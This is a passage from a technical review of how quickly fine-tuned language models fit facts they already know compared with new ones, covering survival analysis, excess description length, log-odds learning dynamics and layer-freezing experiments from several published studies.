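| A | Known | 1 |
| B | Known | 1 |
| C | Known | 2 |
| D | Known | 3 |
| E | Known | 6 |
| F | Unknown | 4 |
| G | Unknown | 6 |
| H | Unknown | 9 |
| I | Unknown | not by 12 |
| J | Unknown | not by 12 |

The Known examples take 2.6 epochs on average. If we drop I and J, the Unknown examples take (4 + 6 + 9) / 3 = 6.3 epochs on average, a gap of 3.7 epochs. But I and J were the slowest of all. Counting each as 12 raises the Unknown mean to 8.6 and the gap to 6.0, and both figures are still too low because I and J would have taken longer than 12 epochs. Dropping them therefore leaves out more than a third of the gap. The median is safer here because it doesn't depend on exactly how long I and J would have taken. It is 2 epochs for the Known examples and 9 for the Unknown ones.

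Survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, uses censored examples without guessing their times. Its basic quantity is S(t), the probability that an example is still unfitted after time t. The Kaplan-Meier curve estimates it as a product over all the times up to t at which the model fitted something:

S(t) = product of (1 − d / n)

Here d is the number of examples fitted at that time, and n is the number still unfitted and under observation just before it. The accumulation curve is F(t) = 1 − S(t), the estimated share fitted by time t. For the ten examples:

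| Epoch | Under observation (n) | Newly fitted (d) | S(t) | F(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

When every example is observed to the end, F(t) is just the fraction fitted so far. The formula becomes useful when some records stop early. Suppose a fault ended the log for J after epoch 5. J counts as unfitted through epoch 5 and then drops out of the calculation, so n is 4 at epoch 6 and 2 at epoch 9, and the final F is 0.875. This is valid only if the reason a record stops is unrelated to how hard the example is. If the experimenter removes examples because they are hard to fit, F(t) will be too high.

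Studies also need a rule for examples that the model answers correctly before training. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi had 22 such facts and censored them at epoch 0, which effectively leaves them out. The alternative is to give them a fitting time of zero. A study should state which rule it used, because these are the best-known facts and leaving them out makes the Known group look slower.

Velocity is the slope of the accumulation curve, V(t) = dF/dt. With epoch-level readings, it is the share newly fitted per epoch, which is 20% in both epoch 1 and epoch 6 of the example. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi smoothed F before taking the slope, which spreads out any burst in the first epoch. The hazard is the chance that a still unfitted example becomes fitted in the next interval. It doubled from 2 in 10 at epoch 1 to 2 in 5 at epoch 6, while the velocity stayed the same. Velocity tends to fall as unfitted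 examples run out, so a falling velocity doesn't show that the remaining examples are harder.

The Cox model compares hazards between groups:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

where x is 1 for Known examples and 0 for Unknown ones, and h₀(t) is the hazard for Unknown examples, which can take any shape over time. The hazard ratio is exp(β). A ratio of 2 means that, at any point in training, an unfitted Known example is twice as likely to become fitted next as an unfitted Unknown one. It doesn't mean that Known examples take half as long.

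For the ten examples, the estimated ratio is 7.1, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 39. The interval is wide because ten examples are far too few for a precise estimate. Without I and J, the ratio drops to 3.9. Coarse logging also affects the estimate, because the Cox model uses the order in which examples become fitted, and examples with the same recorded epoch are tied. Efron's method of handling ties gives the 7.1, while Breslow's method, another common choice, gives 6.2 from the same data.

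The model also assumes that the hazard ratio stays constant throughout training. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tested this assumption, and it failed in all their models, so they describe their ratios, including the one for latent knowledge, as averages over the run. Such failures are to be expected, because once the language model has fitted the easy Known examples, only harder ones remain, and it may fit these no faster than Unknown examples. Estimating the ratio separately for early and late training would show any such change.

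### Excess description length: a measure for whole datasets

Donoway and colleagues' measure, excess description length (EDL), doesn't require fitting times at all. For n training examples it is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i at first sight and L_test is the finished model's average test loss. Suppose the first-sight losses on five examples are 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.5 bits, and the final test loss is 1 bit. EDL is then 14 − 5 = 9 bits, or 1.8 per example. It estimates how much the model absorbed from the training data that helps it predict new data.

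Elicitation and teaching (Donoway and colleagues' term for new learning) should leave different signatures:

| | Elicitation | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| EDL per example as the dataset grows | Falls throughout | Can rise before it falls |
| Total EDL relative to the improvement | Small | Large |
| Bits per trainable parameter beyond which LoRA-type methods lag behind full fine-tuning | About 0.01–0.1 | About 1 or more |

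In a simplified model that explains the rise under teaching, a task consists of 100 separate concepts, and learning one saves 10 bits whenever it comes up. With 20 training examples, most concepts are still missing, the test loss stays high, and EDL is about 0.9 bits per example. EDL peaks at 3.0 bits with about 179 examples and falls back to 1.0 by 1,000 examples, most of which are redundant. A measurement at one dataset size therefore can't identify the signature. A series that starts at 200 examples can't either, because it would show only the fall and look like elicitation. Format learning can also produce an early fall, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens.

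They report these signatures in Llama and Qwen models on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. Teaching a model a prerequisite skill first cut the information it needed for the target task by a factor of 10 to 100, which is good evidence that the measure responds to prior knowledge. *Bits That Count* extends the tests to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following, and finds that a single example can sometimes unlock much of a model's maximum performance.

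Other tests for whole datasets count how many parameters must be trained. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* recovered up to half of a performance gap by training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), the model Gemma learned to express distress, a behavior it already had in hidden form, with 5% of its parameters trained, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek.

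EDL can't be used to judge a single example, because each example's term in the sum depends on when it comes up in training. A question with a loss of 6 bits at the start might have a loss of 1.5 bits at the end, after the model has learned the format or the rule from other examples. A low loss on first sight can therefore mean that the model had stored the answer, had just learned how to work it out, or could easily guess it. Donoway and colleagues treat even the total as an estimate with random error, which shrinks relative to the number of examples only as the dataset grows.

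Another problem is that a low EDL on a set of isolated facts doesn't show that the model already knew them. EDL counts only learning that carries over to new examples. Donoway and colleagues show that it should be about zero for random labels, even if the model memorizes them all. New facts about unrelated places are similar, since learning one doesn't help with the others. Apart from what the model gains by learning the answer format, EDL would stay near zero however many locations the model stored, and it could be negative if training made the model confidently wrong about the rest.

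Unlike EDL, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) scores each training sequence separately. The score is 704 bits minus the sequence's code length under the adapted model, or zero if the result is negative. It measures how much of the sequence the model has stored by the end of training, not how fast the model learned it.

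## How large the gap is in published experiments

At least four groups of researchers have fine-tuned models on known and new facts and tracked how many of each the model had fitted. In all four experiments, the model fitted the known facts first. New facts took roughly four times as long to fit in the two experiments that allow an estimate. The other two show only which kind was fitted first. All four are hard to compare because the researchers defined "known" differently.

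### When the two groups separate

Gekhman and colleagues ran the first controlled experiment, on PaLM 2-S. They drew 6,142 examples from 12 relations and built several training sets with the same size and mix of relations but different shares of Unknown examples. They updated all the model's parameters for 50 epochs at a fixed learning rate. With batches of 128, an epoch took 48 steps.

Accuracy on the development set peaked between epochs 5 and 10. By then the model had fitted most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. This happened in every mixture, so the model didn't fit the Unknown examples more slowly just because there were fewer of them. By epoch 50 it had fitted the whole training set.

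Gekhman and colleagues report training curves rather than fitting times, so their result doesn't give a ratio between fitting times for Known and Unknown examples. Their Known group is also broad. In the pool they drew from, 36% of the Known questions were HighlyKnown, for which the model only had to learn to give its usual answer without solved examples in the prompt. Another 26% were WeaklyKnown, meaning that greedy decoding never produced the correct answer.

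Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 (1.5B and 7B) and Llama 3.1 8B on 8,000 Unknown examples and 8,000 Known examples, using only the easiest Known facts (HighlyKnown). The smallest model reached near-perfect accuracy on the Known facts within one to two epochs, and its accuracy on the Unknown facts rose after that. It finished at 99.0% on the Known facts and 94.6% on the Unknown facts. The two larger models went through the same two stages.

 

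Kaplan and colleagues clearly replicate the finding that models fit Known facts faster than Unknown ones, but the size of their gap is less informative. They left out weakly stored facts, which makes the gap look larger. However, they also chose their learning rate partly for how quickly the model learned Unknown facts, which may have narrowed the gap.

The type of question could also contribute to the gap. In the development data, 36% of the questions about capitals were Unknown, compared with 8 to 11% in the other three relations. Unless the training set balanced the relations, capitals were heavily overrepresented among the Unknown facts, and a capital is rarely the answer to more than one question.

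### How many times longer new facts take

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi measured fitting times directly, using 800 medical codes and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They excluded the 22 codes that the model already produced with greedy decoding, so the facts it had latent knowledge of resemble SliCK's WeaklyKnown category more than the Known group as a whole, and one would expect a smaller gap. Even so, the model took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn these facts and 11.4 epochs to learn the others, a ratio of 3.9. Each epoch included five wordings of each fact, so these averages correspond to about 15 and 57 exposures.

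The true ratio is probably higher. By epoch 20, the end of the run, the model had learned 98.4% of the facts with latent knowledge, 69.7% of those without it, and 71.9% overall. The averages match these percentages only if each unlearned fact was counted as taking 20 epochs, so the true average for facts without latent knowledge must exceed 11.4.

The same figures imply that the model had latent knowledge of only about 60 of the 778 facts. The paper's results section gives the shares learned as 98.4% and 69.7%, but its discussion gives them as 100% and 60%. With so few latent facts, the shares in the discussion would put the overall figure near 63%, so those in the results section are the ones to use.

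The model learned facts with latent knowledge fastest in epoch 2, when it learned 21.1% of them, and the remaining facts fastest in epoch 4, when it learned 9.7%. The rate for facts with latent knowledge fell to zero by epoch 10, when almost none were left to learn. But the other group was about twelve times as large, so the model learned roughly 70 facts from it in its peak epoch, compared with about 13 from the latent group in its peak epoch. Most of the facts that the model learned in the first few epochs may therefore have been ones for which sampling had found no latent knowledge.

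Speed also increased with the amount of latent knowledge. Facts with high latent knowledge (at least 10% of samples correct) took an average of 1.0 epoch to learn, and those with moderate latent knowledge took 3.4. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi call this a dose-response relationship. The difference is statistically significant, but judging from the averages, the top group contained only about a dozen facts, and testing once per epoch was too infrequent to measure how quickly they were learned.

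In a second experiment, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi fine-tuned the model on 400 gene-related codes and tested it on 379 others that it had initially got wrong. Without being trained on these, the model gave the right code for 22 of them at some point, typically around epoch 3. Most of the 22 were among the 40 or so for which it had latent knowledge. A model could likewise fit some examples in a training set early because it was trained on the other examples.

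*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the other estimate of the ratio. After three epochs, its Qwen2.5-1.5B model correctly answered over 95% of the training questions about known facts, but only about half of those about new facts. Suppose the share of facts not yet fitted decays exponentially, at one rate for known facts and another for new ones. To leave at most 5% of known facts unfitted after three epochs, compared with 50% of new facts, the rate for known facts must be at least ln 20 / ln 2 = 4.3 times as high. The assumption is crude, but it predicts that the model would fit about 99% of the new facts by epoch 20, and the observed figure was over 95%.

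### Prior knowledge or popularity

Facts that a model already knows tend to be about well-known things, so the gap could partly reflect familiar names or common answers. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tried to separate these influences with a Cox model. It included three measures of a term's popularity: how many disease annotations curators had attached to it, and how often the term and its code each appeared in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers.

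| Predictor | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Latent knowledge (present or absent) | 2.72 | 1.98–3.73 |
| Disease annotations | 2.42 | 2.06–2.85 |
| Frequency of the code | 1.44 | 1.08–1.93 |
| Frequency of the term | 0.96 | 0.89–1.04 |

The abstract gives 2.6 for latent knowledge, but the difference is small compared with the width of the interval. Latent knowledge still predicts faster learning after adjustment for popularity. The hazards were not proportional, so the hazard ratio is an average over the run.

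Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's ranking of latent knowledge as the strongest predictor depends on the units. The ratio for latent knowledge compares facts that have it with facts that don't, while the ratios for popularity are per standard deviation. The ratio between a term one standard deviation above the average number of annotations and a term one below it is 2.42², or 5.9. Popularity may therefore matter at least as much as latent knowledge, although the model may also have partly stored a well-annotated term without any of the 50 samples revealing it.

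Dang and colleagues avoided the problem by controlling what the model knew. They invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught the model some of these facts through continued pretraining, which resumes the kind of training that produced the model, and held back the others until fine-tuning. Both groups had the same kinds of names, questions and answers, and neither was more popular. This is the best evidence that already knowing a fact itself makes fitting faster. But the model had learned the known facts shortly before fine-tuning, and these may be easier to recall than facts learned in ordinary pretraining.

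An experiment on real data suggests the same, though it measured how much the model learned, not how fast. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, identified training examples that models still got wrong after fine-tuning and collected background documents on the missing facts. They continued pretraining on a mixture that included these documents, then repeated the fine-tuning. The share of examples learned rose from 65.3% to 82.1% on a set of medical questions, and by 15 to 18 percentage points on legal, technical and financial ones.

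### Whether models fit everything in the end

PaLM 2-S fitted every Unknown example within 50 epochs, but by epoch 20 the model in Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's study had learned only 69.7% of the facts it had no latent knowledge of. The shorter run and the training method may both explain some of the difference. Gekhman and colleagues trained all of PaLM 2-S's parameters at a fixed learning rate, while Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used LoRA with a rate that declined along a cosine curve. If one such curve covered the whole run, the rate was below 15% of its starting value from epoch 15 on, so the model had little chance of learning the remaining facts.

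*FineTuneBench* (2024) used commercial fine-tuning services to teach several models the same new facts. The OpenAI models reproduced nearly all the training answers after 30 epochs, while Google's Gemini 1.5 models failed on many of them. The experiment had no comparison group of known facts, so the results don't measure the gap. They do show that fitting can depend heavily on the model and service, so no fixed number of epochs can mark a fact as new. Any cutoff has to come from the same model under the same training settings.

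Xue and colleagues found that incomplete learning is common. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of the training examples remained unlearned after the training loss had stopped falling. They attribute this to five causes:

- the model lacks background knowledge that the example requires;
- the example contradicts something the model learned in pretraining;
- the example contradicts another example in the training set;
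- later training overwrites what the model learned from the example;
- the pattern is rare or complex, and the model gets too little training on it.

Only the first of these clearly involves unknown content. A model can therefore be slow to fit an example, or never fit it, for reasons other than a gap in its knowledge, which makes slow fitting weaker evidence that the content was unknown.

The 15.3% figure is an indirect measure of how many examples the model failed to fit. Xue and colleagues turned each example into a multiple-choice question, asked it five times, and counted the example as unlearned if the model got fewer than 20% of the answers right, meaning none of the five. With four options, a model that guessed at random would get at least one right 76% of the time, so the test can miss unlearned examples. It can also count learned examples as unlearned, because a model that has learned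 to write out an answer may still pick the wrong option.

They also found that extending fine-tuning from 2 to 10 epochs added less than two percentage points to the share of examples learned on each of the four datasets they tried. They conclude that longer fine-tuning does little to fill gaps in knowledge, but this is too strong for simple facts. Dang and colleagues' model had learned about half of the new facts at epoch 3 and over 95% at epoch 20. A likely reason for the difference is that expert questions require more than recalling one fact. Contradictory examples could be another, a risk that Gekhman and colleagues reduced by removing questions with more than one correct answer.

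### Comparing the results

The table covers the four experiments that compared known with new facts.

| Study | Model and training | Data | How facts were labelled | Measure | Known against new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | PaLM 2-S, all parameters | 6,142 questions, 12 relations | SliCK, 10 prompts | Share fitted at the best stopping point (epochs 5–10) | Most against few |
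| Kaplan and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, all parameters | 16,000 questions, 4 relations | SliCK, 20 prompts, HighlyKnown and Unknown only | Training accuracy over time | Near ceiling in 1–2 epochs (1.5B model) against later |
| Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, LoRA | 800 medical codes | At least 1 of 50 samples correct | Mean time to first correct answer | 2.9 against 11.4 epochs |
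| Dang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, all parameters | Facts about invented people | Continued pretraining on the known facts | Training accuracy after 3 epochs | Over 95% against about 50% |

Absolute times in the table are not comparable across studies. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, one to two epochs means one or two exposures to each fact but 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, because the dataset was large and the batches held only 16 examples. In Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's experiment, 2.9 epochs means about 15 exposures but only 360 steps. Known facts therefore took more exposures in the second experiment but more steps in the first. Ratios within a single run are safer to compare.

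All four experiments used questions with short factual answers, such as a name, a year or a code. None measured fitting speed for long answers, which can mix known and new content. They also didn't measure it for skills such as writing code, or for judgments like those in weak-to-strong training, such as whether a piece of code does what the user asked for.

The models were also small or mid-sized. The open models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and PaLM 2-S was the middle of five sizes. Dang and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model, but their fitting figures come from the 1.5-billion-parameter one. A much larger model might need only a few exposures to store a new fact, which would limit the size of the gap, but these experiments can't show whether that happens.

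## Why known facts are fitted sooner

A model could take four times as long to fit new facts as known ones even if it learned both in the same way, because it started closer to the correct answers on the known ones. Two other things could widen the gap. Training on one question changes the model's answers to other questions, and this helps known facts far more than new ones. Learning a new fact may also require changes in parts of the network that can stay as they are when the model learns to state a known one.

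### The head start

The simplest account follows one number per example. Let p be the probability of the target answer, and let z = ln(p / (1 − p)) be its log-odds. The log-odds are 0 when p is one half and negative when p is lower. The loss is −ln p, and a small increase in z lowers it by (1 − p) times that increase. If training moves z at a rate proportional to this slope, then

dz/dt = k(1 − p) = k / (1 + e^z)

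Here 1 − p is the remaining error and k is the learning rate constant. Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^z and integrating gives

z + e^z = z₀ + e^(z₀) + kt

where z₀ is the starting value. So z + e^z grows linearly in time. The answer reaches a probability of one half when z = 0, which happens at

t = (1 − z₀ − e^(z₀)) / k

An answer with a starting probability of 0.2 has z₀ = −1.39 and takes 2.14/k to fit. An answer that starts at 0.0001 has z₀ = −9.21 and takes 10.21/k, which is 4.8 times as long for the same k.

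| Starting probability | Starting log-odds | Time to one half, in units of 1/k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.41 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 2.14 |
| 0.05 | −2.94 | 3.89 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 5.59 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 7.91 |
| 0.0001 | −9.21 | 10.21 |
| 0.000001 | −13.82 | 14.82 |

At low probabilities, each tenfold drop in the starting probability adds about 2.3/k to the fitting time. The improbable answer takes longer because it has further to go, not because training pushes it less. Its remaining error is close to 1, so it initially gets a slightly stronger push than the answer that starts at 0.2.

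Hubbard County, for example, starts at 0.0004 and needs 8.8/k to reach one half. Halfway through that time its probability is still only 3%.

The head start could account for much of the measured gap. Suppose one medical code starts with a probability of 10% and another starts at chance among 19,000 codes. The second takes 3.5 times as long to fit, or 2.8 times as long if the first starts at 5%. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi measured a ratio of 3.9. These starting values are only illustrative, but they show that a fourfold gap can arise with little difference in k. If k didn't differ at all, fitting times would add no information beyond the starting probabilities, which are available before training.

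The calculation simplifies training in several ways. It treats z as something that training adjusts directly, but real training adjusts parameters that many answers share, so k can differ between examples and change during a run. Learning rate schedules also change k, as do optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each parameter. The equation treats time as continuous, but in real training each exposure to an example produces one discrete update. It covers only one-token answers, and it counts an answer as fitted when its probability reaches one half, although an answer can become the most likely one sooner. It also assumes that training on other examples has no effect, which is clearly false.

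### How training on one example moves another

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyzed what a single training step on one example does to the model's predictions on another. For an answer of one token, their decomposition is

Δ log π(x_o) = −η × A(x_o) × K(x_o, x_u) × G(x_u, y_u) + terms of order η²

The step trains the model on question x_u with answer y_u, and x_o is the question whose answers we observe. The learning rate is η. The left side lists the change in log-probability for each token in the vocabulary.

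- **G is the gap.** It equals the model's probabilities for x_u minus the target, which is 1 for the right token and 0 for the others. If the model gives Belmopan 0.60, Punta 0.30 and a third name 0.10, and Punta is right, the gap is (0.60, −0.70, 0.10). The minus sign in the formula turns this into an upward push of 0.70 on Punta and downward pushes on the other two.
- **K is the similarity between the two questions from the model's point of view.** It multiplies the gradients of the model's raw scores on x_o by those on x_u. K is large if the parameter changes that alter the answer to one question also alter the answer to the other.
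- **A keeps the probabilities for x_o summing to one.** It subtracts the average push, weighted by the current probabilities, from every entry.

Ren (2025) illustrates K with handwritten digits in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. A training step on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9, which look similar, but hardly changes the predictions for images of a 0.

The log-odds equation is a special case of the decomposition. When x_o and x_u are the same question and training can move each token's score independently and equally easily, the decomposition gives dz/dt = k(1 − p)(1 + s), where s is the sum of the squares of each wrong answer's share of the total wrong-answer probability. If that probability is spread thinly, s is near 0 and the earlier equation holds. If one wrong answer has all of it, s is 1 and the log-odds rise twice as fast, because lowering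 that answer's score helps as much as raising the target's.

Over a whole epoch, Ren adds the effect of an example's own training step to the effects of the steps on all the others:

change for x_o ≈ −η × A(x_o) × [K(x_o, x_o) G(x_o, y_o) + sum over other examples of K(x_o, x_u) G(x_u, y_u)]

The effects of training on other examples can matter in total even when each is tiny. Suppose a training set has 8,000 questions, and a step on one question moves each of the others by only a thousandth as much as a step on that other question would. If all these effects point the same way, they add up in each epoch to about eight times the effect of a question's own step. If they point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically only about 0.09 times the effect of the question's own step.

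Every example in the set pushes the model toward giving a short answer and nothing else, so training on one example helps the model learn the question format for the others. Learning one fact generally gives little help with the others, and a step on the Benedict example may even push the model toward the wrong county for another town.

Kaplan and colleagues analyze a simplified memory that links each subject's internal representation to an answer. They derive that a training step on a new fact changes another subject's answer scores in proportion to the overlap between the two representations. Teaching the model that the invented town of Bergadena is in Greece therefore makes it more inclined to answer "Greece" for towns with similar representations, whatever country they are in. Each unknown fact needs its own association, and training on other facts can supply it only by luck or because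 the answers happen to agree.

Learning the format also raises the probability of new answers, but not enough to fit them. Suppose the pretrained model begins with a bare answer only one time in five, and otherwise writes a sentence or another question. Learning the format could then multiply the probability of every bare answer by up to five. With a fivefold increase, an answer at 0.15 would rise to 0.75 and count as fitted, while an answer at 0.0002 would rise to 0.001 and still be far from fitted.

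### Evidence that known facts share their progress

The clearest evidence comes from known facts that the model never trained on. In Kaplan and colleagues' standard run, accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% within the first one or two epochs, before the model had learned many of the Unknown facts. When they trained the model on known facts alone, its final accuracy was 99.9% on the training facts and 95.8% on the held-out ones, a difference of only about four percentage points. Accuracy on Unknown facts depended almost entirely on their being in the training set, since Gekhman and colleagues' model never answered more than 3.2% of the held-out Unknown questions correctly.

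Kaplan and colleagues also tracked how the model represented held-out place names in one of its middle layers. Within the first epoch, these representations shifted by about 5% in cosine distance. The shift was the same whether the training data contained invented places with realistic names or random identifiers, so it probably came from learning the task rather than any particular facts.

*Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* reports a similar division for fine-tuning on ordinary text. Models learned the topic and style of the new data quickly and with little of their capacity, while facts took longer and needed much more capacity. Topic and style differ from a question format, but every training example shares them, as it would a question format.

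The shared improvement doesn't extend to all known facts, though. When Kaplan and colleagues trained on HighlyKnown facts alone, accuracy on held-out WeaklyKnown facts fell from about 16% to 4 or 5%. They suggest that the training reinforced a way of retrieving facts that suits strongly stored ones. A simpler possibility is that it raised the probability of the model's first choice, which for a WeaklyKnown fact is usually wrong. By contrast, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's model learned to produce a fair share of the codes that it had latent knowledge of but wasn't trained on. For weakly stored facts, then, the head start is a safer explanation of faster fitting than the shared format.

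The evidence that the decomposition itself describes language models is less direct. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with preferred responses, then tracked the probabilities of other responses to 500 of those prompts. Rewordings of the trained response became more probable at first and less probable later. Ren explains this as an upward pull that weakens as the gap closes, against a steady downward pressure because probabilities must sum to one. Responses that belonged to other training prompts kept getting more probable even though they didn't answer the question, which shows that examples affect each other, sometimes unhelpfully.

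None of these experiments separated known from unknown facts, so applying the decomposition to the gap is an inference. The decomposition also requires small steps, and most of Ren's conclusions assume that the ranking of similarities between examples stays fairly stable during training, which Ren checked on a digit classifier. For longer answers, the formula has to sum over every pair of tokens in the two responses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) avoids this by analyzing only the first token of the response. This works for many factual questions but would not work for the medical codes, which all begin the same way.

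### Where the change is stored

These language models are transformers, networks that alternate between two types of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, for example from a place name to the end of the question. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, and many researchers think they store associations, so that the representation of a subject retrieves facts about it.

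Kaplan and colleagues tested this division of labor by freezing parts of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and training the rest on their mixture of Known and Unknown facts. The table gives the final accuracies.

| Parameters trained | Known training facts | Unknown training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.946 | 0.010 | 0.931 |
| Feed-forward only | 0.997 | 0.941 | 0.782 |
| All | 0.990 | 0.946 | 0.780 |

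When only its attention layers were trained, the model learned to answer nearly all the known questions and almost none of the new ones. It can therefore learn to state what it has stored without making the changes that store something new. The head start alone doesn't explain this result. In the log-odds equation, any positive k eventually takes every answer past one half, so the model should have learned the new facts late rather than staying at 1% on them. Either attention-only training gave the new facts a k close to zero, or it was so slow that the run ended before the model learned them. Kaplan and colleagues had chosen the learning rate for training the whole network, so a higher rate might have let the attention layers learn more.

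Training the feed-forward layers alone brought out known facts at least as well as training the attention layers alone. Since either part of the network can do this, the test doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning does it through the attention layers. Which part was trained mattered only for the new facts.

The location of the trainable parameters seems to matter more than their number. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters of rank 16 on all the layers, and the model still learned about 95% of the Unknown facts, even though these adapters have far fewer trainable parameters than the attention layers. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the attention layers have too few parameters, since the feed-forward layers of such models are several times larger.

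Training smaller parts of the model separately gave some intermediate results. Training any one of the four matrices in each attention layer gave about half a percent accuracy on Unknown facts and 91 to 94% on Known facts. In the feed-forward layers, training only the matrices that read the input gave 24% on Unknown facts, and training only the matrix that writes the output gave 9%. Accuracy on Unknown facts reached 94% only when all the feed-forward matrices were trained together.

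The split between attention and feed-forward layers did not hold in larger models. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, training all the attention parameters still let the model learn enough new facts to disturb old ones. Kaplan and colleagues had to train only a single attention matrix to get the stability they had seen in the 1.5B model. A model can therefore learn new facts without changes to its feed-forward layers, so someone who trains only the attention layers of a 7B model can't assume it will learn no new facts.

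In the theoretical paper *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) study a small network that instantly refits its output weights using the features it already has, while its hidden weights slowly learn a missing one. They build this difference in speed into the training rule, so their result can't be evidence that language models have it.

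### How a model becomes able to recall facts

The experiments so far start from models whose pretraining the experimenters did not control. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers from scratch to see how fact learning begins. They invented a population of people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and place of residence. They generated biographies by filling in sentence templates and shuffling the sentences. For each person, they kept some templates out of training and measured the model's loss on the attribute words in sentences built from those templates. A model that had only memorized its training sentences would do badly.

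The default model had eight layers and 44 million parameters, and it learned in three phases.

1. It very quickly learned how common each attribute value is, such as which universities have many graduates. Its loss fell to the level of an ideal guesser who knows these frequencies but nothing about any individual.
2. The loss then stayed at that level. This plateau lasted almost in proportion to the number of people in the population.
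3. Finally the model began to connect individuals with their attributes, and its accuracy rose.

Each person appears less often in a larger population, so the proportionality suggests that each person must appear a roughly fixed number of times before the model can start learning individual facts.

The network changes during the plateau even though the loss hardly moves. To recall a fact, it has to combine the parts of a name, look up the person in its feed-forward layers, and carry the requested attribute to the position where it predicts the answer. Until the attention layers learn that last step, little of the training signal from a wrong answer reaches the name, so the feed-forward layers have little to learn from.

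Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by saving a reference model at various points in its training, then training new models from scratch while forcing them to use the reference model's attention patterns. Patterns from later in the plateau made the new model learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau eliminated the plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than untrained ones. At that stage, the reference model attended mainly to the words indicating the type of attribute and little to the name.

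The log-odds equation fails during the plateau. With a constant k, every exposure to a fact should raise its log-odds, but the model makes almost no progress on individual facts. In effect, k stays near zero until the recall circuit exists.

A pretrained language model has already built such circuits, so fine-tuning on new facts shouldn't require another such plateau. In support of this, Zucchet and colleagues found that the attention patterns of a model trained on one population stayed very stable when they fine-tuned it on new people. But the model learned very little about the new people in the first few hundred steps, while its accuracy on the old ones collapsed. It made progress on the new people only with longer training. They reproduced the main features of this behavior in a simple network with one hidden layer and no attention, which suggests that the feed-forward associations are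 the slow part. Kaplan and colleagues' freezing test on the 1.5B model supports the same conclusion.

Unknown facts take longer to fit partly because the model must unlearn wrong answers as well as learn the right ones. As soon as the model began to learn facts about the people in its training data, it also began to make confident wrong predictions about people it had never seen. Its loss on those people's attributes was therefore higher than the ideal guesser's when fine-tuning on them started. An experimenter who estimated a new fact's starting probability from the number of plausible answers would set it too high, and could wrongly attribute the extra time to a lower k.

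## What one example's fitting time can show

Someone judging a single weak label or training question has one fitting time rather than two group averages. Suppose a model fits an answer at step 40, in a run where Known examples take 50 steps on average and Unknown ones take 200. The model may have stored the answer in pretraining. But the answer may also have started with a high probability, been easy to learn, or been fitted early by chance in this run. An experimenter can control for most of these other explanations, but the result is still only a probability that the model already knew the answer, and it depends partly on how many of the dataset's examples are Known.

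### Correcting for the starting point

In the log-odds equation, z + e^z rises by k with every step, so two readings are enough to estimate an example's learning rate constant:

k = (z_t + e^(z_t) − z₀ − e^(z₀)) / t

Here z₀ is the log-odds of the target answer before training and z_t is its log-odds after t steps. When the answer reaches a probability of one half, z_t is 0 and the numerator becomes 1 − z₀ − e^(z₀). The table applies the formula to three invented facts.

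| Fact | Starting probability | Step at which it reaches one half | k per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 40 | 7.91 / 40 = 0.198 |
| B | 0.001 | 160 | 7.91 / 160 = 0.049 |
| C | 0.2 | 40 | 2.14 / 40 = 0.053 |

A and C are fast and B is slow by fitting time alone. After the correction, B and C have nearly the same k, and A's k is about four times as high. C had a short fitting time only because it started close to one half.

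The precision of the estimate depends on how often the probability was logged. If we only have readings at steps 32 and 64, A's probability passed one half somewhere between them, and its k could be anything from 0.12 to 0.25. With more readings, it's better to plot z + e^z against the step number. A straight line supports the equation and its slope is k, while a bend means that k changed during training. It's best to leave out readings above a probability of about 0.9, because e^z is 49 at 0.98 and 99 at 0.99, so a tiny error in the probability can badly distort the plot.

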